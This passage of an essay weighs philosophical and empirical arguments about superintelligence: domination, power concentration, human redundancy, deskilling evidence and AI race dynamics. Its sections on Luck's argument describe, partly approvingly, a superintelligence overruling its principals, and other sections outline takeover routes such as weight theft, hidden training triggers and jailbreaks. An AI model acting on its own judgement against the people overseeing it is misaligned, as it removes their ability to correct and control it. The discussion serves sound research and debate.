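Sparrow has a better argument when he warns that fixing a machine's motives would also fix its idea of what is good for people. A superintelligence permanently committed to human safety might ban mountaineering out of pure goodwill, even if climbers protested that they would rather take the risk. It would then be following its view of their interests instead of the climbers' own view, which is what Pettit means by arbitrary interference. Its designers could avoid this only by making it give way when people object. But a machine that always gave way would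 be obedient, and someone would have to decide whose objections counted.

### People already live under powerful states

No citizen acting alone can resist the police of a modern state. If living beside something much stronger makes people unfree, then nearly everyone is unfree already, and a superintelligence would do little to change that.

One answer, drawn from Sparrow's remarks about overthrowing governments, is that a single citizen cannot resist the state but millions together can, and officials know it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes a similar point about institutions that majorities do not control directly, such as an independent central bank. Insofar as these institutions do not dominate people, it is because the people they act for can still monitor, contest and override their decisions. If an institution does dominate people, republicans recommend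 narrowing its mandate, strengthening oversight or replacing its officials. These reforms would achieve little if the domination came from the gap in ability between AI and people. The paper adds that Pettit's framework was not built to explain what control could mean over an agent that vastly outperforms everyone contesting its decisions.

This answer is less comforting when applied to dictatorships. Many people have lived and died under governments they had no realistic chance of removing. By republican standards those governments dominated them severely, yet many of these people had lives worth living. Pettit treats freedom from domination as a matter of degree. Showing that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people therefore isn't enough to show that it would be a catastrophe.

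A superintelligence's power over people would be worse than a dictator's if it were permanent. Dictators die, their officials quarrel over the succession, and their subjects sometimes get another chance. A superintelligence need not die, and it might never make the kind of mistake that brings down a regime. Humanity would then have permanently lost secure control of its future. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether people can still have a good future when only the machine's goodwill makes it possible. Sparrow would say that such a future is not good enough, but someone who cares mainly about health, comfort and friendship could reasonably disagree.

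### Freedom weighed against lives saved

If a superintelligence would cure most diseases, a person with a fatal illness might gladly accept it as a master. Sparrow replies that benefits that require giving up freedom "would need to be spectacular indeed", but he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pet. His argument is therefore a strong reason against building a superintelligence, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it. He does not try to estimate how large the benefits would be.

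Luck uses an analogy to explain why the best case matters. People board planes, although planes sometimes crash, because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended with everyone's release after a few traumatic days, they would refuse to board without asking about the odds. Similarly, if the best possible outcome of superintelligence is being a pet, and that is itself bad, nobody needs to calculate the chance of something worse before rejecting it. Luck notes that this assumes the alternatives are not worse still, since passengers might board even the hijacked plane to escape a burning city.

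Luck doubts that being a pet must be bad. He compares a friendly superintelligence with God, whom he takes to be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good. People could not overthrow God or meet God as an equal either, so by Sparrow's reasoning anyone who values freedom should hope that God does not exist. Religious people who find this absurd must reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck thinks others should hesitate too. He asks whether anyone ought to wish that no advanced and thoroughly benevolent alien civilisation existed. He also quotes Pettit wondering whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he describes.

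Luck's comparison is ingenious, but hoping that a powerful being exists is different from building one. The builders of a superintelligence would be responsible for putting everyone else under its power, but no human would be responsible for God's power. Luck's example also makes God good by definition, whereas people would have to judge a machine's goodness from its behaviour.

Luck has another argument that does not depend on religion. He imagines two futures in which humanity grows decadent and decides to destroy or subjugate every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In one, its superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and the plan succeeds. In the other, the superintelligence can overrule people, and it stops them. The second future is clearly better, even though people in it have a master. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally" rather than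 maximally free, meaning as free as possible while still allowing interference by an agent that would interfere only when it was right to do so.

Luck draws on the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who has argued that parents should keep some power to interfere arbitrarily in their children's choices, because removing it would deprive the children of good care and intimacy. He accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. Parenting is still a poor model for superintelligence, because children grow up, and in the meantime relatives, teachers and courts can restrain a bad parent.

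In both of his futures, Luck also tells the reader in advance that the machine is right, but people living under such a machine could not be sure of that. If it stopped them from doing something they thought harmless, they could not tell whether it had prevented an atrocity or made a mistake. *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"* (Koutsakis and Giannakaki, 2024) calls Luck's approach highly problematic if people understand how superintelligence works, and even more so if they do not. Luck himself says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people.

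### A machine with no will of its own

Domination in Pettit's sense requires someone who can interfere or refrain as they please. A dam may hold back enough water to drown a town, but it does not dominate the town, because it cannot choose whether to flood it. If a superintelligence were only a mechanism for carrying out a fixed procedure, perhaps it too would have no arbitrary will and could not be anyone's master.

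Sparrow does not answer this objection directly, since he assumes that a superintelligence would be an agent with desires. But a republican has a good reply. Luck cites Arnold and Harris, who define power over a person as arbitrary unless effective rules or procedures give *that person* control over its use. A machine could follow its procedure so consistently that the people under it knew exactly what it would do, and still leave them no way to change the procedure.

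Even if the machine has no will, anyone who can choose or rewrite its procedure does, and that person has power over everyone who lives under it. If nobody can rewrite it, people have lost control without anyone else gaining it, much as they do in gradual disempowerment. Strictly speaking, nobody would dominate them, but they would be no better able to run their own affairs.

### Why obedience concentrates power

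Even a ruler whom no law restrains needs soldiers and officials, and their ability to refuse orders limits the ruler's power. Someone who commanded a perfectly obedient superintelligence would not need them, and so would escape that limit.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that making AI more obedient could increase the danger from its owners. They build on the philosopher Simon Friederich's 2023 argument that a completely aligned AGI tries by definition to do what its operators want, "whatever that is". By AGI, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mean a machine much better than people at every kind of intellectual work, which is close to superintelligence.

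The argument has four steps:

1. An aligned machine pursues the goals of some group, which might be a single person.
2. It gives no weight to anyone outside the group, except insofar as the group cares about them.
3. It is powerful enough to overcome everyone outside the group.
4. The group can therefore do what it likes with everyone else.

Many people who worry that machines will rebel already accept the third step. If a hostile superintelligence could overpower humanity, an obedient one could do so for its owner. The owner might seize control secretly, or use the machine to persuade whole populations to willingly accept him as leader.

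An AI that disobeys would be of little use to an aspiring dictator, because he could not rely on it to carry out a long plan. The better an AI follows instructions, the more he can do with it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that making AI more aligned tends to reduce the risk that AI will seize power but increase the risk that people will use AI to seize it.

They do not think reducing one risk must always increase the other. If the group in the first step included everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody would be left outside it to suffer. A machine might also be aligned well enough to prevent a takeover but too loosely for anyone to use it for a grand plan. Or it might keep the goals its makers first gave it, and stop obeying when their goals changed. That would make it harder to misuse, but its goals might then differ more and more from theirs, which brings back the danger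 of a machine nobody controls.

Current training methods give some support to the idea of a tradeoff. Companies use ratings from people, or from another model, to make their systems helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a system more useful to anyone, including someone with terrible aims. Training for harmlessness is the main protection for everyone else, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Another method, which directly alters a model's internal activity, can make the model more honest or less prone to seek power, but it can also do the opposite. The researchers who introduced "constitutional AI", which replaces much of the human feedback with feedback from a model, acknowledged that the method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that drawing conclusions about superintelligence from today's language models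 is speculative.

Even if a good owner used the machine only to cure diseases and feed the hungry, other people would still depend on his continuing to do so. By Pettit's standard he would dominate them, just as a friendly machine would. They would also have to worry about whether power would corrupt him and who would control the machine after him.

### Who could seize power, and how

The designers have the most direct route to power over other people, because they know how to change the machine's goals and could make it serve them while the public believed it served everyone. A government or an employer could also coerce well-meaning designers into doing this. Someone might also plant a hidden instruction during training that made the machine obey him later, perhaps without the machine being able to detect it.

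Outsiders could try to steal the machine's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They could then retrain it to obey them, which would put them in much the same position as its designers. Thieves have a strong motive because training a leading model is very expensive. Even organisations that spend heavily on security, including the CIA and Google, have suffered severe breaches.

Ordinary users would have less control, but there would be many more of them. Some already get round the safeguards on today's models with carefully worded requests, and doing so once with a much more capable machine could cause enormous harm. A user would probably find it harder to establish lasting rule than to do damage, since the company could cut off their access.

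These routes don't make a seizure of power likely in any particular year. Designers may be decent people, and colleagues, rivals or the courts may stop those who aren't. But these checks work only if people act before the machine is powerful enough to defeat them.

### Dividing control among many machines

One way to prevent this is to ensure that nobody has a monopoly. If several companies and countries had machines of similar ability, each could resist an attempt by another to take over. But the machines would have to stay roughly equal, and one owner might pull ahead, for example if his machine was better at designing its successors. The owners would also have to remain rivals, even though they could gain more by agreeing to rule together. And defence would have to be about as easy as attack. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, which makes it easier to deter, but a superintelligence might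 undermine a rival through sabotage and manipulation that nobody could trace.

People who owned no machine would still be in a weak position. Several masters who keep one another in check may leave their subjects some room to act, but the subjects are not free unless they can influence that balance themselves. Giving everyone an obedient machine would help only if the machines were comparable in power. An assistant running on a citizen's phone could do little against a company that could run a million copies of something better.

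Developers could widen access by publishing their models' weights. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see benefits in this because it prevents a few actors from holding all the power and lets independent researchers study AI safety. But it also lets anyone remove the safeguards. Whether publication makes people safer therefore depends on how much harm a single user could do, and the case for it weakens as models improve.

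### Dividing command over one machine

A society could instead build one very powerful machine and divide the authority to command it. For example, the machine might use force only if a legislature and a court both approved. This resembles the separation of powers in a constitution, but it would also need technical protection. If an engineer could retrain the machine to ignore the court, the court's authority would be only nominal. Independent inspectors would have to be able to check whose orders the machine actually followed, and understand it well enough to detect tampering.

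In principle, the machine could answer to everyone, which would meet the argument about people left outside the group. But someone would have to decide how it should combine the wishes of people who disagree. If it followed the majority, it could oppress minorities as effectively as any dictator. Preventing that would require rules about which protections minorities deserved, and the people who wrote those rules would hold much of the power that everyone was supposed to share.

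### Machines that refuse, and machines that people can stop

Designers might also build a machine that refuses to help anyone dominate others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that it would usually resist misuse successfully, because it would be more capable than the people attempting it. But its makers would have to give it the right goals and make them hard to change. Making goals hard to change conflicts with another aim of safety research, which is to keep machines "corrigible", so that people can correct them if something goes wrong. Anyone who can correct a machine can also redirect it to bad ends. If nobody can correct it, it acts on its own judgement, and people must hope that it refuses only the orders it should.

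Republican political theorists would prefer people to keep a practical ability to override the machine, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that freedom from domination requires it. But a superintelligence is assumed to be more capable than the people who would have to override it. They could be confident of succeeding only if they built something less powerful, such as a system with narrow goals or one whose work they could still check. They would then have to give up some of the benefits and trust that nobody else would build the more powerful machine.

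Governments could reduce both dangers without first deciding what kind of machine to build. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest measures to slow the race between developers, independent assessments before a system's release, clear liability for harm and checks on who is using the most capable models. Slowing the race would give companies more time to find out whether their machines are obedient and outsiders more time to find out whom the machines obey. Such measures can do more against human misuse than against a machine that already has the ability and the will to take over, because would-be dictators depend for a while on access, money and other people's cooperation. Governments would have to act during that period, while they could still enforce the measures against whoever controlled the machine.

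## The argument that work, skill and human ties would lose their place

If governments act in time to prevent machines, or their owners, from dominating everyone else, people could be free, rich and safe. Machines might still do nearly everything better than people, however. This alone might be a grave loss, apart from any effect on wages and bargaining power, because people value being useful, mastering a skill, achieving something difficult, relying on one another and judging for themselves. They rarely think to defend these goods, because everyday needs such as feeding children, repairing roofs and setting broken legs have always given people chances to enjoy them.

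### Which losses could policy prevent?

A doctor is useful because her work makes her patients better off. Suppose a machine becomes a better doctor than she is and can see everyone. Her patients would then do just as well if she stopped working. A government could let her keep her salary and her consulting room, but it could make her useful again only by keeping the machine from her patients. Some of them would suffer for it, so few doctors would want this.

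Skill is easier to save, because a machine that plays the violin perfectly doesn't stop a child from learning. Children would stop learning if schools dropped music or if nobody encouraged them through the years of playing badly, and policy could prevent both. Surgical skill would be harder to preserve, because few people would train for ten years as a hobby and no patient would volunteer to be practised on.

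Some achievements would remain too. Climbing a mountain is hard even where a helicopter could land on the summit, and people still do it. But nobody can be the first to cure a disease that a machine has already cured, and any policy that reserved the discovery for people would delay the cure.

People would still rely on one another when they wanted help from a particular person. A neighbour who mends boilers is easy to replace, but a girl who wants her father to teach her to swim won't be satisfied with a better instructor. However, people often come to enjoy each other's company because they first needed each other's help, and neighbours who never have to borrow a ladder may never meet. Clubs, schools and parks could give them other reasons to meet.

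People could still judge for themselves, but doing so would become risky. If a machine is right about a child's fever far more often than the child's mother, she risks the child's health by following her own judgement. Even if the law protected her right to decide, using it to overrule the machine would be unwise.

### Bostrom's solved world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for a 2014 book about the danger superintelligence poses to humanity, considers the most extreme loss of human usefulness in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He supposes that everything goes right and people reach a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. He asks what they would then have to live for.

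His answer depends on a distinction between shallow and deep redundancy, which Hammerton (2024) sets out in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people still have to do some things for themselves, such as exercising to stay fit and studying to learn. In deep redundancy, people don't have to do even these things. Microscopic machines could train a person's muscles while she slept, and a machine could write a new language into her brain. Strong AI with good enough robots could bring about shallow redundancy, but deep redundancy would require technologies that may never exist.

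Bostrom considers shallow redundancy a relatively superficial problem that people could solve by developing a leisure culture. In such a culture, education would prepare people for hobbies, sport, art, nature and conversation instead of jobs. He gives historical precedents for this kind of culture.

He is more tentative about deep redundancy, though broadly optimistic. Even if lives in such a world had less meaning, he argues, they could have enough pleasure and beauty to make up for it. Machines could also keep people active by designing tasks that stretched their abilities, which he calls "artificial purpose". People already enjoy something similar when they do a crossword whose answers are printed at the back of the newspaper. But a crossword takes about an hour, and part of its appeal is that it is a rest from things that matter. It is much less clear that a whole life of such tasks would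 satisfy anyone.

Bostrom also questions whether such lives would have less meaning. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value, which nobody could do if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, with better opportunities to do so than they have now, and asks why that isn't enough. They disagree about whether meaning requires making a difference. Someone who nurses a dying friend cannot prevent the death, yet few people would call those weeks meaningless. But she still makes a difference of a kind, because the friend needs her there.

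Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure and beauty against lost meaning, so a reader cannot tell whether the gains would make up for the loss. Bostrom's assumption that technology would make human nature "fully malleable" raises another problem. If people could have their brains altered to feel fulfilled, feeling fulfilled would no longer be good evidence that their lives were going well.

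The writer Calum Chace finds a solved world implausible, because every problem people have solved has revealed several new ones. That may well continue, but new problems would give people something to do only if machines were not better at solving those too.

### Danaher's case for games

John Danaher, a legal scholar at the University of Galway, is more enthusiastic. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he sees human obsolescence as "an opportunity for optimism". He thinks work oppresses most people and makes them miserable, so society should end it sooner. Once free from need, people could invent and play games and explore virtual worlds more absorbing than any they have known.

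Games suit this purpose because they need human effort by definition. The philosopher Bernard Suits described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could drop the ball into the hole by hand, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. A machine that can play better therefore doesn't make her effort pointless, because she isn't trying to get the ball into the hole as efficiently as possible.

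Bostrom places much of the remaining value in what people could feel and appreciate, while Danaher places it in what they could do. Danaher's answer would preserve skill, difficulty and friendship between players, but not usefulness to anyone outside the game. He knows that many readers will find a retreat to virtual worlds distasteful.

His case against work is also narrower than it seems. Many jobs are miserable because of low pay, long hours or a bullying manager. A care worker can suffer from all three and still be glad that somebody needs her. Automating her job would free her from the manager, but the people she cares for would no longer need her.

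### Retired people, heirs and chess players

Retired people already live without having to work, and many of them are happy. But most have decades of work behind them, and they are still needed, since families rely on grandparents for childcare and charities rely on older volunteers. Unemployed people have just as much free time and usually fare worse. When the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, sociologists found that the villagers borrowed fewer library books than before, although they had far more time to read. They were also very poor, so the effect of losing work cannot be separated from the effect of losing income. Retired people have an income and a socially accepted reason for not working. If machines did all the work, everyone might have both, which supports Bostrom's view that shallow redundancy is manageable.

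People who inherited wealth are a better test in one respect, because many of them have never needed to earn a living. Some have wasted their lives and others have done a great deal. Charles Darwin could spend decades studying barnacles, pigeons and the origin of species because his family was rich. His example shows that people can find a purpose without needing a wage. But his work was useful because nobody else had done it. In a world of superintelligent machines, a rich naturalist could study barnacles just as happily, but a machine could have told him anything he discovered.

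Chess is the most encouraging case. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human player. People still play chess, compete for the world title and watch each other's games, and they also learn from the machines. The game has kept its place partly because tournaments forbid players to consult a computer, so winning is still a human achievement.

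However, chess players, unlike surgeons, never met a practical need that machines could take over. Patients need operations, so hospitals could not ban machines from the operating theatre to preserve surgeons' achievement. Some players of such games also take defeat by machines hard. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. When he retired three years later, he explained that even if he became the best, there was an entity that nobody could defeat.

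### Do doctors lose their skill?

The best-known evidence that people lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The clinics then used it for only some colonoscopies. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the period of about three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both groups, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their career. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

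The software may not have caused all of that fall. The two groups of patients differed in sex ratio and in how many were sedated, and adjusting for such differences rarely removes their effect entirely. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which could strongly affect what they find because they inspect the bowel during withdrawal. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

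A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before | With AI | After |
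|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in their performance.

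Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, any loss of skill might fade once doctors stop using the software. But this explanation does not fit easily with *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of 4,712 patients at a Japanese centre that put the software in half its rooms. Over three years, detection without the software did not decline. The doctors may have been improving with practice, which would hide some loss of skill, but the Polish result now looks less secure than it did in 2025. Sánchez (2026) reviews the wider evidence in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concludes that studies of harm from relying on AI do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

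All these studies measure skill by what doctors find when the software is off. If a much stronger system were always available and almost never wrong, patients would lose nothing when their doctors' skill declined. The doctors might still lose something they valued, but a detection rate can't measure that.

Sánchez also describes a trial that bears more directly on whether people would still be useful. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so on this test the doctors' involvement made the result worse. However, this was one trial with written cases, and a doctor with a real patient also has to find out which facts matter and persuade the patient to accept treatment.

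### Do pupils stop learning?

Schoolchildren who rely on AI may never acquire a skill. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; final version 2025). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with a version of ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI.

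KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on a later test. Pupils with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had practised alone. The harm therefore came from the design of the first version, and a better design prevented it. Pupils might not have asked for the better design, because those who used AI were too optimistic about what they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

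FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as further evidence that pupils use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

The Turkish pupils still had reasons to learn mathematics, including exams and future jobs. Strong AI might remove many of those reasons, so it could have few pupils even if it were a superb tutor. A four-session trial cannot show how many children would study mathematics for its own sake.

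### Can machines replace company?

The evidence on loneliness is mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less with other people. But the researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more.

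Short conversations with a chatbot can reduce loneliness. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session, and on most days they were less lonely afterwards than a control group. Loneliness also fell in the control group, so not all of the improvement was due to the chatbot. The analysis left out anyone who missed a day, which may have excluded people who found the chatbot unhelpful.

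A month is too short to show whether people would let their friendships lapse, and a stronger system might be much better company than today's chatbots. A loneliness score also leaves out part of what people get from one another. Someone with an artificial companion may feel less lonely even though nobody relies on her for anything.

### Handing over judgement

*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of people handing their judgement to AI, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote it. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read and rate the conversations. On a four-step scale, the models' ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time.

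They looked for conversations that could lead a user to believe something false, adopt value judgements that were not her own, or act against her values. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and sent the messages unchanged. A few later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

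In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that a user had acted against their own values. They found no confirmed case of a user adopting value judgements that were not their own. But they could see only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed anyone who realised their mistake a month later or never realised it.

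In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. Users who had apparently come to believe something false also gave more approval than average, while those who had acted against their values gave less. The share of risky conversations in this sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different users were leaving ratings.

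A stronger system would probably make fewer factual mistakes, but that would give people more reason to let it decide for them. *Who's in Charge?* would not necessarily count this as harm, since it defines disempowerment by outcomes and not by whether people keep the ability to choose. It compares some lost skills to navigating by the stars, which people can give up without harm once they have GPS. But if a machine made every choice exactly as a woman would have made it, she would no longer be running her own life, even though that life would fit her values perfectly.

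## The argument that strong AI will be built whatever anyone decides

Someone could agree that strong AI would take away people's power, their usefulness and their habit of judging for themselves, and still see no point in objecting. If somebody is going to build it anyway, refusing to help only lets others build it first.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest version of this argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. Their interest in the conclusion is a reason to check each step of the argument, though it doesn't make the conclusion false.

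### The argument step by step

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, somebody soon invents the next.
2. If a technology gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, nobody can prevent it for good. Governments can at most delay or regulate it.
3. Machines that replace workers entirely will eventually outcompete tools that help workers do their jobs.
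4. Such machines would therefore give their adopters an overwhelming advantage, and someone will build them whatever anyone else decides.
5. The benefits of automating all work will probably far exceed the costs.
6. People should therefore hasten full automation instead of delaying it.

This is a strong version of technological determinism, in which physics and incentives leave people little choice. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had already made a similar argument in *Progression of the Inevitable*, citing trends in technical progress that continue at the same pace despite attempts to change them.

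### Inventions made twice

Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876, so people would still have had the telephone if Bell had never been born. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

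Famous cases of simultaneous invention can't show how common they are, because nobody keeps a list of the inventions that only one person made. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% reported that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on, which implies a risk of about 2.5% of being beaten over a whole project. In structural biology, more than one team independently worked out about 2.9% of protein structures. Among American patent applications, the rate was at most about 0.02%.

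These rates suggest that for many ideas, nobody else is about to make the same discovery. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea stays at 2 to 3% a year, an abandoned idea has a 54 to 67% chance of still being unpublished after 20 years. Research also diverges when groups of scientists are separated. During the First World War, research on the two sides grew less similar each year. After the Cold War, Soviet work helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

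An average scientific paper is a poor guide to strong AI, however. The review acknowledges that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas already known to be important. Several rich companies are pursuing strong AI at once, and if one gave up, the others would probably carry on.

But Hall and Héroult both wanted cheap aluminium, and nobody was trying to stop either of them. Their case shows that the invention didn't depend on any particular inventor, but not what would happen if most governments cooperated to prevent an invention.

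### Societies that developed apart

When the Spanish conquistador Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation and his had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials, hereditary nobles and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods such as the octopus, which evolved independently but work in much the same way.

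The comparison is good evidence that societies develop along broadly similar lines over thousands of years, but poor evidence that they reach the same stage at the same time. Cortés had steel, gunpowder and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs lacked. A gap of a few centuries is small in the history of a civilisation, but if strong AI were delayed that long, no one now alive would see it built.

Luke Drago, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, replied in *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) three weeks after the essay appeared. He points out that one of the essay's examples of convergence, the wheel, is also a counterexample. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads rather than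 pull carts. Either way, a society can evidently know about an invention and hardly use it.

Drago also calls the theory unfalsifiable. If a society fails to develop something, a determinist can always reply that it will do so eventually, or that the invention can't have been decisively useful. Barnett and colleagues have a partial answer, because they give reasons for thinking that some technologies are easier to resist than others. For example, countries could limit nuclear power because they had other sources of energy, and human cloning would take decades to bring any advantage. People can judge these factors in advance, and strong AI would plainly be useful. But this answer narrows the theory to technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages, so examples such as aluminium and street grids now give it little support.

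### Would full automation beat tools?

Barnett and colleagues argue that machines that replace workers would outcompete machines that assist them, and they use room cleaning as an example. A company could give each cleaner a better vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm, but every room would still need a person. If it instead built a robot that cleans without help, a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to assist workers at first, while its abilities are limited, and to replace them later.

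The example assumes that the robot is good enough and cheap enough, which is roughly what strong AI would mean for intellectual work. Drago thinks tools that assist people could stay competitive for longer than the example suggests. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out of firms, for much the same reasons as Barnett and colleagues do. The two groups disagree about whether the result would be good and whether anyone can prevent it.

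A firm that keeps its human workers is at a competitive disadvantage only when its rivals are free to replace theirs. A government could in principle impose the same limits on automation on every firm in its territory, so the claim that nobody can prevent full automation depends largely on rivalry between countries.

### If one country holds back, another may not

Many people who want to build strong AI quickly say that if their own company or country holds back, a less scrupulous rival will win. This argument assumes less than Mechanize's because it doesn't need a theory of history. It can succeed even if humanity as a whole is free to stop, as long as no single developer can stop the others.

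The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 that the United States set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful case, also in 2024. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could use some of that lead to work on safety and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

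Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that racing could leave a country overtaken, at war or no longer in control of its own AI.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet racing to superintelligence. Neither China nor the United States shows the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. But talk of a race might persuade China to join one, and China might win.

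A race could also cause a war. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments could each believe that they would win. A government that feared falling permanently behind might attack its rival's data centres, or a crisis might escalate over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Automated weapons would give leaders less time to think. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge reasons for doubt, including that both sides have nuclear weapons and that many leaders will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

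Critics of the race to build strong AI worry most that people will lose control of it altogether. Making AI safe takes time, and a developer that skips the work may finish first. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety or for the public to debate it. Most of this concerns machines whose goals conflict with people's. But speed would be a problem even with non-hostile machines, because citizens would have less time to protect their income and political rights before employers and governments stopped needing them.

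Aschenbrenner's plan is meant to reduce the danger of losing control, but several things must go right for it to work. The leading country must reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then persuade or force its rival to accept the safety regime. It must also be willing to use its lead to work on safety, although Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. Its own leaders must not use the superintelligence to make themselves dictators.

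### Two developers and the chance of catastrophe

An invented example shows how two developers could race even though both would prefer not to. Suppose A and B are both close to strong AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both go slowly and 20% if at least one races. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Otherwise, they share benefits worth 100. Each gets 50 if they go at the same speed, but if only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20.

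Each developer's average result is its share of the benefits multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If both go slowly, for example, each averages 50 × 0.9 = 45.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A 45, B 45 | A 16, B 64 |
| **A races** | A 64, B 16 | A 40, B 40 |

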